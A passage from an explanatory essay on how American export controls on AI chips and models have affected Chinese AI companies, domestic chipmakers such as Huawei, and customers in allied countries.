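They seem to do both. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American policy. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had more reason to make the controls look effective, but Chinese companies were also renting restricted chips abroad, which suggests that they couldn't get enough good chips at home.

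The controls also appear to have helped Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker NVIDIA chips that the United States still allowed, which left more of the market to domestic suppliers. That October Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang wanted permission to sell there, so his figures call for some caution, but NVIDIA's share clearly fell. In January 2026 Z.AI announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. The company had an especially strong reason to try, because it had been on the Entity List for a year.

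However, China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips. As with its space station, it wanted independence before anyone shut it out. The controls probably made Chinese AI companies more willing to buy domestic chips that were worse than NVIDIA's, which guaranteed Chinese chipmakers customers while they improved their chips.

The net effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited access to chips. The best Chinese models trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap could reflect a real delay from the controls, or the controls may have mattered little, since followers usually trail leaders anyway. The Su-27 and the Indian rocket engine suggest that dependence on a supplier can last a decade or more when the missing part is hard to make. Advanced chips are at least as hard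 to make as those engines, so controls on chips have a better chance of causing a long delay than controls on models, because any determined rival can use an open model in place of a closed one.

Restrictions on models may change the plans of friendly countries more than China's. Chinese companies already couldn't buy Claude, so the June suspension had little effect on them. But customers in allied countries lost a service they had paid for, without warning, because of an American government decision. Those customers can't quickly train their own frontier model, but they can download a Chinese one.
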